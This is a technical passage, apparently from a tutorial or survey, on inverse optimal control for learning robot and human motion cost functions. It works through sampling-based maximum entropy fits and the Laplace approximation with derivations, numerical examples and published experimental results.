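The formula still needs a normalising constant. Kalakrishnan, Theodorou and Schaal fitted weights to a fixed set of sampled trajectories in 2010. Aghasadeghi and Bretl let the set grow:

1. Sample trajectories around the demonstration and put them in one set with it.
2. Give each trajectory in the set the probability exp(−S/λ), divided by the sum of exp(−S/λ) over the set. Find the weights that make the demonstration most probable.
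3. Use a path integral optimiser to find the lowest-cost trajectory under these weights.
4. Add that trajectory to the set and return to step 2. Stop when the cost gap between the demonstration and the cheapest other trajectory has almost stopped changing, in relative terms.

Step 2 uses iterative scaling, which subtracts ln(f̃ₙ/E[fₙ]) from the weight of feature n. If the feature totals 4 in the demonstration and its expected total under the model is 10, the weight rises by ln 2.5, or about 0.92. The standard version requires non-negative features and divides the step by their largest total on any trajectory. The printed rule omits this divisor, so the features have to be scaled to sum to at most one on every trajectory.

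Steps 3 and 4 search for low-cost trajectories that the first samples missed. If every sampled path around the cup has a higher cost than the demonstration, the fit may look excellent even though a straight path through the cup would have a far lower cost. The optimiser finds this straight path, which then makes up a large share of the sum, so the next fit has to raise the cost of being close to the cup.

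Aghasadeghi and Bretl tested the method on a simulated point mass that moves in a plane from (0, 0) to (1, 1). A dynamic movement primitive, a formula for movements that always end at a given goal, generated the path, and ten basis functions set its shape. The cost included six features, each a sum of many Gaussian bumps at random places, whose weights were unknown. The algorithm was given the costs for missing the goal, arriving at speed and effort. It learned from one demonstration, produced by a path integral optimiser, and 50 roll-outs sampled around it.

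The learned costs produced better trajectories over the iterations, as measured by the true cost. Aghasadeghi and Bretl call these results preliminary and leave a rigorous evaluation and a comparison with other methods to future work. The test also favoured the method, because the demonstrator and the learner used the same optimiser and the same family of paths.

If K samples come from a density s(τ), the average of exp(−C) over them approaches ∫ s(τ) exp(−C(τ)) dτ as K grows, rather than Z. The fit therefore uses s(τ) exp(−C(τ)) as the model. This would be exactly the path integral distribution if the samples came from the uncontrolled system and C contained only the state costs. When the samples come from around the demonstration, the model unintentionally gives extra weight to trajectories close to it, and each trajectory added in step 4 changes that weighting. Later methods correct for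 this with importance sampling, which divides each term by s(τ).

### Smooth variations around each demonstration

By contrast, Kalakrishnan, Pastor and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Objective Functions for Manipulation*, kept all the samples close to the demonstrations. Their method compares each demonstration with slightly altered versions of itself, so the demonstrations need only be locally optimal. It never solves a planning problem while learning. It computes the features of every sample once, and after that each change of weights needs only arithmetic.

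The alterations have to be smooth. If a motion's waypoints are a hundredth of a second apart and each is shifted independently by about a centimetre, the typical acceleration rises to about 245 metres per second squared, 25 times that of gravity. Comparing a demonstration with such samples would show only that people avoid extreme accelerations.

Mainprice, Hayne and Berenson (2016), in *Goal Set Inverse Optimal Control and Iterative Re-planning*, describe the sampling in detail. They draw samples from a Gaussian centred on the demonstration with covariance σR⁻¹, where R now equals KᵀK and K is a matrix that turns waypoints into accelerations. Deviations with little acceleration are therefore the most common. (They print K as a banded matrix with 1, −4, 6, −4, 1 in each row, but these are the entries of KᵀK when K takes second differences, so the printed matrix is probably R.) STOMP, a motion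 planner from 2011, uses the same kind of noise to explore around a trajectory.

For one demonstration τ_d and samples τ₁ to τ_S, the fit minimises

θ·f(τ_d) + log [exp(−θ·f(τ₁)) + … + exp(−θ·f(τ_S))] + ρ(|θ₁| + |θ₂| + …)

The first term is the cost of the demonstration, and the second is the logarithm of the sum that approximates Z. With several demonstrations, both terms are summed over all of them. Both are convex in the weights, so for a given set of samples, any local minimum is also a global one. The last term, an L1 penalty of strength ρ, sets the weights of unhelpful features to exactly zero, so a researcher can include many features. Ordinary gradient methods handle this penalty badly because it has a corner wherever a weight is zero, so Mainprice and colleagues use a solver that keeps the sign of each weight fixed within a step.

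Kalakrishnan and colleagues applied the method to two problems. The first is redundancy resolution. An arm with seven joints can hold its hand at a given position and angle with the elbow in many different places, so software that computes joint angles from the hand's position needs a cost function to choose among the possible postures. The second is learning a cost function for whole trajectories, which a planner can use to move the arm to grasp and manipulate objects. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems shows a demonstration for each problem. In the first, a person moves the robot by hand into a preferred posture for grasping a flashlight. In the second, the person guides the arm from its home position to the grasp. Kalakrishnan and colleagues report that their method outperformed earlier algorithms in high-dimensional settings.

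### What the local comparison computes

A short derivation, which is new here and does not come from the papers, shows what the fit approaches with many samples. Write a sample as the demonstration plus a variation δ, where δ is Gaussian with mean zero and covariance Σ. Near the demonstration, the cost changes by about gᵀδ + ½δᵀHδ, where g is the gradient and H the Hessian. The average of exp(−(gᵀδ + ½δᵀHδ)) over the variations is a Gaussian integral:

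det(I + ΣH)^(−½) · exp(½gᵀ(Σ⁻¹ + H)⁻¹g)

The cost of the demonstration itself cancels. What remains of the log likelihood, apart from a constant that depends only on the number of samples, is

½ log det(I + ΣH) − ½gᵀ(Σ⁻¹ + H)⁻¹g

The first term favours weights that make the cost curve steeply upwards around the demonstration. The second penalises weights under which the cost slopes there, since some small change would then have lowered the cost. If H is positive definite and the variations grow in every direction, the expression approaches the Laplace approximation, ½ log det H − ½gᵀH⁻¹g, up to a constant that does not depend on the weights. With a finite spread, the formula requires only that Σ⁻¹ + H be positive definite, so the cost may curve slightly downwards in some directions. The sampling itself needs no derivatives.

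The spread has a large effect on the weights. Take the earlier example of a wrist that passes the cup at a sideways displacement y, with the cost θy² and a mean y² of 4 over the demonstrations. The exact maximum entropy fit gives θ = 0.125. Maximising the expression above gives:

| Standard deviation of the variations (cm) | Fitted weight θ |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.063 |
| 1 | 0.066 |
| 2 | 0.077 |
| 4 | 0.101 |
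| 10 | 0.120 |

With very small variations, the weight is half the correct value, even with unlimited samples and demonstrations. With variations of 2 cm, which match the person's own, it is still 38% too low. The bias arises because each demonstration is at the centre of its own samples and the likelihood doesn't account for this. Comparing the demonstration with one variation at a time would avoid the bias. Each of the two motions is equally likely to arise as a variation of the other, so under the maximum entropy model the probability that the motion with cost C₁ is the demonstration, rather than the one with cost C₂, is exactly exp(−C₁)/(exp(−C₁) + exp(−C₂)). Shrinking all the weights by the same factor would leave the planned path unchanged, but with several features the weights may shrink by different factors.

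Wider variations reduce the bias but need more samples, because only the few samples with low costs contribute much to the sum. If the demonstration is exactly optimal and variations add an average of half a unit of cost in each independent direction, estimating the sum to within about 10% takes about 100 samples for 5 directions and 1,700 for 20. It takes about 2.4 million for 70 directions, and a seven-joint motion with 100 waypoints has 700.

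Smooth noise makes the problem manageable. If the position and velocity at both ends stay fixed, 84% of each joint's variance is in a single shape, a bulge to one side, and another 11% is in an S-shape. Seven joints then have roughly 7 to 14 directions that matter, and a few hundred samples would be enough for these at this spread. But the samples carry little information about features that depend on the fine shape of a motion.

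Small sample sets can also make the weights grow without limit. If some set of weights gives the demonstration a lower cost than every sample, doubling those weights raises the demonstration's estimated probability further. The L1 penalty normally stops this. However, the formula that Mainprice and colleagues print leaves the demonstration out of the sum, as above, so the first two terms can decrease without limit and a weak penalty may not be enough. Adding the demonstration to the sum, as Aghasadeghi and Bretl do, keeps those terms from falling below zero, so any positive penalty is enough.

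### Tests with obstacles

*Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti, 2025) compares two of these methods with a new one, which generates its samples by solving an optimal control problem under each successive cost. The older methods are the 2010 version, which uses a fixed set of samples, and Aghasadeghi and Bretl's version, which adds samples as it runs. Both older methods began with 20 local samples. One task was to steer a point mass past obstacles to a target, and the other was to reach around four boxes with a simulated seven-joint arm. The table gives the true cost of the trajectory planned with each learned cost, as a multiple of the lowest cost.

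| Task | Fixed local samples (2010) | Growing set (Aghasadeghi and Bretl) | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass, 1 obstacle | 3.6 | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| Point mass, 4 obstacles | 12.5 (missed target) | 11.8 (missed target) | 1.19 |
| Point mass, 5 obstacles | 12.3 (missed target) | 1.16 | 1.13 |
| Seven-joint arm | 42 (missed target) | 1.18 | 1.14 |

With the fixed samples, the arm mostly stood still. Mehrdad and colleagues trace this to a conflict between two features. One rewards reaching the goal, and the other penalises large values of the state, which for the point mass means being pulled back towards the start. The fit did not lower the second weight at the end of the motion, probably because the samples were perturbed movement primitives. These all end near the goal, so features of the final state hardly varied among them. The arm task also had 37 features but only 20 samples, so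 if negative weights are allowed, there are almost always weights that make the demonstration beat every sample by any chosen margin.

The growing set reached 55 trajectories on the arm and did much better, but its weights rose far beyond what the task needed. With four obstacles, the penalty for being close to them outweighed the pull towards the target. On the arm, Mehrdad and colleagues had to limit all weights to between 0 and 1, because otherwise the learned cost kept the robot from moving.

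Mehrdad and colleagues implemented all three methods themselves and caution that a better implementation is always possible. Their comparison also omits the 2013 method, which shares an author, Righetti, with their paper. That method's L1 penalty might have prevented some of the failures, but it couldn't have supplied information missing from the samples. In the arm test, only the new method's set contained trajectories that passed through the boxes, and those trajectories show most directly why a detour is worthwhile.

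### Predicting how people reach

Mainprice and colleagues used the 2013 method to predict how a person reaches across a table while working beside someone else. They used motion capture to record ten pairs of participants, who stood shoulder to shoulder and placed coloured balls on pegs in a fixed order, six times per pair. The model of each person's upper body and right arm had 23 variables, so a motion of 100 waypoints was a list of 2,300 numbers.

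The features were 16 distances between the two people's bodies, several measures of smoothness, and the distance from a resting posture. Motion capture records no forces, so the cost function contained only positions and their changes over time. Mainprice and colleagues let the final posture vary in the samples but kept the hand on its target. If every sample had ended in the same posture, they could not have inferred which final postures people prefer. They also discarded samples that hit the table or the other person, and set the weight on obstacles manually.

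A planner then predicted new motions with the learned weights. The baselines were two hand-tuned cost functions, one that penalised only acceleration and one that gave acceleration and the 16 distances equal weight. The scores below come from dynamic time warping, which adds up the distances between two motions after aligning their speeds, so lower is better.

| Test | Measured at | Learned cost | Acceleration only | Acceleration and distances |
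|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 motions to one goal region, each left out in turn | hand | 17.8 | 18.3 | 20.4 |
| | joints | 61.3 | 69.7 | 76.1 |
| 20 motions by several people | hand | 9.7 | 10.5 | 12.8 |
| | joints | 46.0 | 43.0 | 50.7 |

The learned cost was best in three of these four comparisons, and the pattern was the same when the planner updated its prediction as the other person moved. Its margins over the acceleration-only cost were small, such as 0.8 for the hand in the second test, with standard deviations of 7.9 and 8.9. Neither baseline included the resting posture, which had a large learned weight, so some of the improvement may come from including that feature rather than from the method that set its weight. The distances between the two people had little effect on the predictions, and the wrist-to-wrist distance had none.

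Updating the prediction did help in one motion where the other person's arm got in the way, lowering the score for the joints from 49.2 to 36.2. The method also beat a statistical model that recognised one of four goal regions from the start of a movement. But that comparison favours the planner, because Mainprice and colleagues gave it the point that the hand would reach.

They then used the same weights to predict how people reach when working next to a robot, with 2,120 motions from 15 participants. The learned cost outperformed both baselines in all eight runs. The predictions improved as people got used to the robot. People hesitated more in the first run, and a planner that always moves towards its goal cannot reproduce a pause. These results are stronger evidence that the weights transfer to a new situation, though the table and task were the same.

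### Learning which objects to avoid

In *Reproducing Expert-Like Motion in Deformable Environments Using Active Learning and IOC*, Phillips-Grafflin and Berenson applied local sampling to a task modelled on surgery. A surgeon inserting a probe has to push tissue aside and prefers to push the less sensitive tissue. In their simulation, six soft objects formed the faces of a hollow cube, and a user steered a probe between them to a target inside. The cost was each object's deformation multiplied by its sensitivity. The user gave 12 demonstrations, one for each pair of neighbouring objects, and the software generated 100 smooth variations of each.

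If a sample deformed at least one object less than the demonstration did, and no object more, it would have a lower cost under any positive sensitivities. No such sensitivities could then make the demonstration optimal, even locally, so Phillips-Grafflin and Berenson replaced a demonstration whenever they found such a sample.

| Object pair | True sensitivity | Learned sensitivities |
|---|---|---|
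| Low | 0.2 | 0.100 and 0.101 |
| Medium | 0.4 | 2.85 and 8.57 |
| High | 0.8 | 959 and 1,000 |

The learned sensitivities are in the correct order, but the ratio of the highest to the lowest is about 10,000, when the true ratio is 4. No demonstration touched the two highly sensitive objects, while some of the sampled variations presumably did. Raising the weights on those objects increased the cost of the samples without increasing the cost of the demonstrations, so the weights rose until they came near the upper limit of 1,000. Phillips-Grafflin and Berenson appear to minimise the ratio of the demonstration's cost to the total cost of its samples instead of maximising the exponential likelihood, but maximising the likelihood without a penalty would also tend to push these weights up. The demonstrations show that the user prefers to avoid an object, but give little information about how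 strong that preference is.

The learned order of the objects' sensitivities was mostly enough for choosing which ones to push. With an hour of computing per path, a planner that used the learned values almost always deformed the same class of object as the user. Eight of the demonstrations went through low-sensitivity objects, and on those tasks the planned paths had on average 1.3 to 2.1 times the true cost of the demonstration, which Phillips-Grafflin and Berenson attribute to the limited planning time. On one other task, the planner found a route with about half the user's cost by pushing low-sensitivity objects where the user had pushed medium-sensitivity ones. Although that demonstration was at best locally optimal, the learned values still ranked the objects correctly.

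A test with a real robot went less well. After one demonstration, the robot moved an L-shaped block among soft objects. One object had the highest permitted sensitivity in the learned cost function because the demonstration had not disturbed it, but the robot still deformed it heavily. The planner had only five minutes for this task, and the low-cost passages were narrow.

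## The Laplace approximation around a demonstration (2012)

Kalakrishnan and colleagues sampled smooth variations of a demonstration to find out how quickly the cost rises when the motion changes a little. If the cost is smooth, its first and second derivatives give the same information without sampling. In 2012, Levine and Koltun used these derivatives to replace the partition function with a Gaussian integral, which has an exact formula in any number of dimensions. As with the sampling method, the demonstrations need only be locally optimal.

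### From the integral to a formula

With deterministic dynamics and a fixed starting state, the total cost is a function C(u) of one long vector u, which lists every component of every action. Let d be the length of this vector, which is 700 for seven torques over 100 time steps. If a neighbouring motion has the actions u + δ, its cost to second order is

C(u + δ) ≈ C(u) + gᵀδ + ½δᵀHδ

where g is the gradient of the cost and H its Hessian, both taken at the demonstration. Completing the square gives

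gᵀδ + ½δᵀHδ = ½(δ + H⁻¹g)ᵀH(δ + H⁻¹g) − ½gᵀH⁻¹g

Only the first part on the right depends on δ. If H is positive definite, integrating exp(−cost) over all δ is an ordinary Gaussian integral, and

Z ≈ exp(−C(u) + ½gᵀH⁻¹g) · √((2π)ᵈ/det H)

The probability density of the demonstration is exp(−C(u))/Z. The cost C(u) cancels, which leaves

log p(u) ≈ −½gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log det H − (d/2) log 2π

With several demonstrations, one adds up these log likelihoods. (Levine and Koltun's formula is for rewards, so its first term has a plus sign and its determinant is that of −H.)

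### Slope and curvature

The quadratic has its minimum at u − H⁻¹g, where the cost is ½gᵀH⁻¹g lower than at the demonstration. The slope term, −½gᵀH⁻¹g, is therefore the negative of the cost reduction the person could have achieved by adjusting the motion to that minimum. A given slope matters more in a direction with low curvature, because the minimum is further away. For example, a slope of 1 means a possible reduction of 0.005 where the curvature is 100, but 0.5 where the curvature is 1.

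The curvature term, ½ log det H, favours steep basins because they make neighbouring motions less probable, which raises the probability density of the demonstrated one. Doubling the curvature in any one direction adds ½ log 2, or about 0.35, to the term.

Without the curvature term, weights of zero would fit perfectly, since a flat cost has no slope anywhere. Englert, Vien and Toussaint's *Inverse KKT* has this problem because it minimises the squared length of the gradient, after removing whatever part contacts and other constraints can explain. It rules out the zero solution by requiring the weights to add to one. The fit is then a quadratic program, which standard solvers handle quickly, but it no longer estimates how consistently the person chose. The squared length of a gradient also depends on units. Measuring a gripper's opening in millimetres instead of metres changes how much its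 slope counts relative to the slopes for the joints, but gᵀH⁻¹g stays the same.

### An example with two weights

Suppose that a person sets a single control u, such as a throttle, and that the cost is a(u − 1)² + bu². The weight a pulls the control towards 1 and b pulls it towards 0. The gradient is 2a(u − 1) + 2bu and the Hessian is 2(a + b), so the log likelihood of one demonstration is

−(a + b)(u − a/(a + b))² + ½ log(2(a + b)) − ½ log 2π

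The cost is lowest at u = a/(a + b). The ratio of the weights determines where this minimum is, and their sum determines how steeply the cost rises around it. Because the cost is quadratic, the Laplace approximation is exact here.

Two demonstrations, at 0.7 and 0.9, give these totals:

| a | b | Slope terms | Curvature terms | Log likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | −0.1 | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| 40 | 10 | −1 | 4.6 | 1.8 |
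| 400 | 100 | −10 | 6.9 | −4.9 |
| 10 | 40 | −37 | 4.6 | −34.2 |

The best fit is a = 40 and b = 10. These weights put the bottom of the basin at 0.8, the mean of the demonstrations, and give the model a variance of 1/(2 × 50) = 0.01, which matches the variance of the demonstrations. But two demonstrations are too few to estimate the variance well. The usual unbiased estimate divides by one less than the number of observations, which would double the variance here and halve both weights.

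With a single demonstration at 0.8, the likelihood has no maximum. Whenever a = 4b, the bottom of the basin is exactly at the demonstration and the slope term is zero. The curvature term then increases by 1.15 each time both weights grow tenfold. The demonstration therefore determines the ratio of the weights but not their scale.

The same holds for any number of actions. Multiplying all the weights by s multiplies the slope term by s and adds (d/2) log s to the curvature term. The best s therefore makes gᵀH⁻¹g, averaged over the demonstrations, equal d. At that scale, the person appears to waste an average of half a unit of cost per action component, as in the linear-quadratic model. A numerical optimiser's demonstrations contain almost no waste, so the fitted weights become very large and their size depends mainly on when the optimiser stopped. A penalty on large weights keeps them finite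 but then determines their scale.

Smooth human movement can cause a similar problem. If a reach with 700 torque values wastes only 10 units of cost under some initial weights, the best-fitting scale multiplies those weights by 35. If the features approximate integrals over time, recording the same reach twice as often doubles d but hardly changes the waste, so the best scale roughly doubles. At best, then, only the ratios between weights can be compared across recordings with different time steps.

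### Fitting without planning

If the cost is a weighted sum of features, then g = Σ θₖgₖ and H = Σ θₖHₖ, where gₖ and Hₖ are the gradient and Hessian of feature k along the demonstration. These do not depend on the weights, so a computer has to work them out only once. With h = H⁻¹g, the derivative of the log likelihood with respect to a weight is

−hᵀgₖ + ½hᵀHₖh + ½ tr(H⁻¹Hₖ)

This is the gradient from the exact model, expected features minus demonstrated ones, with a Gaussian in place of the full distribution. The Gaussian has mean u − h, the bottom of the basin, and covariance H⁻¹. Expanding feature k to second order and averaging it over this Gaussian gives the demonstrated value plus exactly the expression above. In the throttle example, (u − 1)² averages 0.05 and u² averages 0.65, both in the demonstrations and under the model with a = 40 and b = 10.

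For such a cost, the log likelihood is concave wherever every demonstration has a positive definite Hessian, so any local maximum in that region is also the highest point in it. The concavity follows because gᵀH⁻¹g is jointly convex in g and H, and log det H is concave. Levine and Koltun maximise the log likelihood with L-BFGS, a standard gradient method that estimates second derivatives from successive gradients. They also describe a version with a nonlinear cost, a Gaussian process, to which this guarantee does not apply.

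Like the sampling method of 2013, this one never has to search for the best trajectory under the current weights.

### Derivatives through the dynamics

Most features describe states, but the formula needs derivatives with respect to actions, and each action affects all later states. Let the dynamics be xₜ₊₁ = F(xₜ, uₜ), and let Aₜ and Bₜ be the derivatives of the next state with respect to the current state and action. Action s then changes a later state t at the rate Aₜ₋₁ ⋯ Aₛ₊₁Bₛ. Collect these products in one large matrix J. If no feature mixes states with actions, the chain rule gives

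g = C_u + JᵀC_x

H = C_uu + JᵀC_xxJ + (C_x times the second derivatives of the states with respect to the actions)

where the subscripts mark derivatives of the cost with respect to states or actions alone. The 2012 paper has an indexing error in its formula for J, as Levine and Koltun note on their project page, so an implementation should start from the products above.

The direct method builds H and solves the linear system Hh = g. The work grows with the cube of d, so doubling the length of a motion multiplies the work by eight. For 700 actions, this is only on the order of a hundred million operations, and Levine and Koltun consider the direct method quite feasible for paths of moderate length.

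Longer paths call for a method whose work grows only in proportion to their length. This becomes possible after dropping the last part of H, the one with the second derivatives of the states, which amounts to linearising the dynamics around the demonstration. What remains is a linear-quadratic problem, and the backward recursion solves it one step at a time. Park and Levine, in *Inverse Optimal Control for Humanoid Locomotion*, write out this version. In terms of costs, each step computes

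- Q_x = c_x + AᵀV_x and Q_u = c_u + BᵀV_x
- Q_xx = c_xx + AᵀV_xxA, Q_ux = c_ux + BᵀV_xxA and Q_uu = c_uu + BᵀV_xxB

from the derivatives V_x and V_xx of the value function at the next state, and then updates them:

- V_x becomes Q_x − Q_uxᵀQ_uu⁻¹Q_u
- V_xx becomes Q_xx − Q_uxᵀQ_uu⁻¹Q_ux

The log likelihood of the action at that step is −½Q_uᵀQ_uu⁻¹Q_u + ½ log det Q_uu − (m/2) log 2π, where m is the number of action components. Adding these up over time gives the log likelihood of the whole motion. The term c_ux also covers features that mix states with actions.

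Unlike the recursion for linear-quadratic problems, this one includes the slopes V_x and Q_u, because the demonstration is not at a local minimum of the cost. Its matrices also change from step to step, because the curvature of the features varies along the path.

A two-step example shows that the recursion agrees with the direct formula. As before, the wrist is x centimetres from its intended path, each action shifts it by u, and the cost is x² + u² per step plus the square of the final distance. The wrist starts at x = 1, and the person chooses shifts of −0.5 and then −0.2.

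| Action | Q_u | Q_uu | Saving, ½Q_u²/Q_uu |
|---|---|---|---|
| second (−0.2) | 0.2 | 4 | 0.005 |
| first (−0.5) | 0.5 | 5 | 0.025 |

The direct method gives g = (0.6, 0.2) and a Hessian with rows (6, 2) and (2, 4). Its determinant is 20, which is 4 × 5, and ½gᵀH⁻¹g is 0.03, the sum of the two savings. The total cost of the person's actions and the resulting distances is 0.63, compared with 0.60 for the best possible pair of actions. The slope for the first action is 0.5 in the recursion and 0.6 in g because the recursion assumes that the second action would adjust to any change in the first.

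The part of H that the linearised version drops does not vanish at an optimum, because the slopes of the state and action costs cancel there but need not be zero separately. Suppose someone turns a one-metre link to reach for an object 1.5 metres to the side. When the link is at angle u, its tip is sin u metres to the side, so a cost of (sin u − 1.5)² is lowest at 90 degrees, where the link points straight at the object. The true curvature there is 1, but the linearised curvature is zero because all of the curvature comes from the dropped part. If the object were only half a metre to the side, 90 degrees would be a local maximum of the cost, with a curvature of −1, and the linearised version would again give zero. Levine and Koltun found similar results with and without linearisation on their test problems, but it is worth checking fully stretched arms with the complete Hessian.

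### How far the quadratic holds

The approximation is accurate if the person's deviations are small compared with the width of the basin. The earlier cup example shows what happens when they are larger. The cost of passing the cup at a sideways distance y is 0.05y² + 10 exp(−y²/50), which is lowest at 8.3 centimetres on either side. With y as the action, the table compares the saving predicted by the quadratic, ½g²/H, with the true difference in cost between each demonstration and the best path.

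| Demonstrated distance y (cm) | Curvature H | Predicted saving | True saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.262 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| 8.3 | 0.277 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.186 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.100 | 2.54 | 1.35 |
| 4 | −0.005 | undefined | 2.10 |

On the far side of the basin, the quadratic's prediction is nearly exact. Towards the cup, the cost flattens into a ridge, and the quadratic extends the slope much too far. From a demonstration at 5 centimetres, it places the best path at 12.1 centimetres. Under the true weights, the approximation makes such a demonstration look far less probable than it is, so the fit will tend to move away from those weights.

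The more common form of the Laplace approximation expands the cost at its minimum, where the gradient is zero. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) finds the optimal action numerically, then uses this form to normalise the probability of a person's action. For the cup, this form would use the true difference in cost, and the only error would be in the area under the peak. At the best path on the right, the Gaussian's area is about 5% smaller than the true integral over that side. If all the weights were ten times larger, the error would be about 0.4%. But this form requires solving a planning problem for each new set of weights, which Levine and Koltun avoid by expanding at the demonstration.

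Neither form accounts for costs that begin away from the point of expansion. *Moment Matching, GANs, and all that*, a chapter of a draft textbook, gives the example of an autonomous vehicle on a road where crossing the boundaries incurs a high cost. The most probable path does not touch the boundaries, so they have no effect on the Gaussian, and the sampled paths spread sideways as if the road had no edges.

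Suppose a feature is zero inside the road and grows with the squared distance beyond the road's edge. If every demonstration stays inside, the feature's gradient and Hessian are zero along all of them, so the likelihood is the same for any weight on the feature. The 2013 sampling method could still learn something about the weight, because some of its variations would cross the edge. A feature that rises smoothly before the edge, such as a Gaussian bump, would make the likelihood depend on the weight, but the shape of the bump would then affect the learned weights.

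### Demonstrations on a ridge

If H is not positive definite, the cost is flat or curves downwards in at least one direction, and the integral over the quadratic is infinite. Checking for a zero or negative determinant catches only some of these cases. Two downward directions give a positive determinant, so the formula returns a meaningless number. A Cholesky factorisation is a safer check because it succeeds only for positive definite matrices.

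Flat directions arise when some combination of actions has no effect on any feature. For example, if the cost of a seven-joint arm depends only on the position of the hand, the elbow can swing without changing the cost. A squared-torque feature with a positive weight gives such directions some curvature.

Downward directions arise when the demonstration lies on a ridge or at a saddle, a point where the cost rises in some directions and falls in others. A good set of weights will normally avoid this, but the search has to start from weights for which the likelihood exists. Levine and Koltun therefore add an artificial feature whose gradient is zero and whose Hessian is the identity matrix at every demonstration, which in effect adds a cost for departing from the recorded actions. Giving this feature a weight r changes H to H + rI, which is positive definite if r is large enough. They double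 r until this holds for all the demonstrations. In the cup example, a demonstration at 3 centimetres has a curvature of −0.114 under the true weights. Starting from r = 0.01, four doublings raise r to 0.16 and the curvature to 0.046.

The artificial feature must be gone by the end of the fit, because it would explain any demonstration equally well. Reducing r too quickly can leave H nearly singular and make the computation unstable. Levine and Koltun use an augmented Lagrangian method, which adds the term λr − ½μr² to the log likelihood and repeats three steps:

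1. Maximise the sum over r and all the other weights.
2. Replace λ by λ − μr, which makes a positive r more costly in the next round.
3. If r has not decreased, multiply μ by 10.

The changes in λ accumulate until the best value of r is zero. The penalty ½μr² alone would need a very large μ to get the same result.

The repair works only if some set of weights makes the Hessian positive definite at every demonstration, and those weights may not be the true ones. In the cup example, the cost is ay² + b exp(−y²/50), with a true ratio a/b of 0.005. For a demonstration 3 centimetres from the centre of the cup, the curvature is positive only if a/b is above 0.0107, so one such demonstration excludes the true weights, however many good ones accompany it. With any ratio above 0.0107, the best path passes no more than 5.6 centimetres from the centre, compared with 8.3 centimetres under the true weights.

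This can be common. Under the true cost, about 3.5% of paths drawn from the maximum entropy model pass within 4 centimetres of the cup, where the curvature is negative. Among 100 demonstrations drawn from that model, the chance of at least one such path is about 97%, so more data would make the problem worse. If all the weights were ten times larger, which describes a more consistent person, fewer than one path in a billion would come that close. For data with occasional clumsy motions, it would be sensible to check which demonstrations keep r above zero and refit the weights without them.

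### What the method needs to know

The formula uses second derivatives of every feature. Levine and Koltun point out that the method evaluates these derivatives only once, so numerical differences are practical when no formula for them is available. Features with jumps remain poorly suited, such as the number of time steps that the wrist spends within five centimetres of the cup. A small enough change to the motion normally leaves this count unchanged, so its first and second derivatives are zero and its weight has no effect on the likelihood. The absolute value of a torque has a slope but no curvature away from zero, so it can shift the optimum to one side but never makes the basin around it steeper.

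The method also needs a model of the dynamics, to get the matrices A and B, and a record of the actions. Cameras record only the body's movement, so Park and Levine first had a simulated humanoid track a runner's joint angles and used the resulting torques as the demonstrated actions. An error in the simulated body's mass or in the tracking changes g, and the fit provides no way to distinguish this from a poor choice by the runner.

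The 2012 formulation covers only deterministic dynamics and motions of fixed length. When the length is fixed, a constant penalty per time step adds the same total to every trajectory and its derivatives are zero, so the method cannot learn how much a person values finishing early.

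## What locally optimal demonstrations can and cannot teach (2012 to 2015)

Levine and Koltun argue that assuming only local optimality requires less of the demonstrator. Their example is a driver who takes every turn well but follows a poor route. They add that people may find locally optimal motions easier to provide in complex tasks.

They also call local optimality a strictly less restrictive assumption than global optimality. This is true of perfect demonstrations, because a trajectory with a lower cost than all others also has a lower cost than its neighbours. It is less clear for noisy ones. The full model can still assign a low probability to a clumsy motion near a ridge of the cost, but the Gaussian approximation fails there.

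### Tests with simulated experts and human drivers

Levine and Koltun first used a simulated expert that takes continuous steps across a plane. The true cost is lowest in the centre and high in four areas around it, and it includes a penalty on the squared length of each step. They produced locally optimal demonstrations by starting from random actions and improving them until no small change helped, and globally optimal ones by solving the problem on a grid.

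The learning methods received 25 evenly spaced Gaussian bumps and the squared step length as features, which together can represent the true cost well. To score a learned cost, Levine and Koltun took 32 new random starting points and computed two globally optimal paths from each, one under the learned cost and one under the true cost. The score was the difference between the true costs of the two paths. They repeated each test eight times with new starting points for the demonstrations.

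With enough demonstrations of either kind, the Gaussian method converged to the correct behaviour. The maximum entropy method on a grid did not converge when the demonstrations were only locally optimal, and it also had discretisation error. Dvijotham and Todorov's method, which learns a value function instead of a cost, generalised poorly to parts of the plane that the demonstrations had not reached.

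This is good evidence that wrongly assuming global optimality does harm. But the conditions suited the Gaussian method, because a local optimiser produced the locally optimal demonstrations, which therefore met the method's assumption almost exactly. The random starting points probably also helped. Each demonstration shows how the cost slopes along one path, and paths from many starting points cover most of the plane. If all the demonstrations had begun in one corner, the weights of the distant bumps would have had little effect on the likelihood.

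The second test used the planar arms on which the grid method could handle at most two links. The cost depended on the position of the arm's tip. As Levine and Koltun added links, computing time grew exponentially for Dvijotham and Todorov's method but slowly for the Gaussian method, and the quality of the Gaussian method's learned costs did not get appreciably worse.

For the third test, people drove a simulated car with continuous steering, accelerator and brakes. Levine and Koltun used sixteen 13-second examples of each of three driving styles. The aggressive driver cut off other cars, the evasive driver went fast but kept clear of them, and the tailgater followed closely. The features were speed, distance from the lane centres, and Gaussian bumps around the other cars. The table compares held-out human drives with paths planned from the same starting states using the learned costs. "Close"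 means within two car lengths.

| Style | Driver | Average speed (km/h) | Time close behind (s) | Time close in front (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | learned | 158.1 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| | human | 158.2 | 3.5 | 16.7 |
| Evasive | learned | 150.1 | 7.2 | 3.7 |
| | human | 149.5 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| Tailgater | learned | 97.5 | 111.0 | 0.0 |
| | human | 115.3 | 99.5 | 7.0 |

The three styles are easy to tell apart in the learned paths, and the learned speeds for the first two match the human's almost exactly. The learned tailgater, however, is 15% slower than the human one and never drives close in front of another car. The human probably overtook some cars to follow others. A planner that works by small improvements would rarely find such a manoeuvre, because it would have to leave a good position behind one car before reaching another behind the next. The learned cost could also be wrong.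 This test has no known true cost and no competing method, so we cannot distinguish between the two explanations from its results.

### One control and two basins

A single control u is enough to show how the local and the full model can disagree. Let its cost be

C(u) = 8(u² − 1)² − cu

The first term has two equal minima, at −1 and +1, with a hump of height 8 between them. The unknown weight c tilts the cost, making the right minimum lower if c is positive and the left one lower if c is negative. Suppose all the demonstrations are at u = −0.984.

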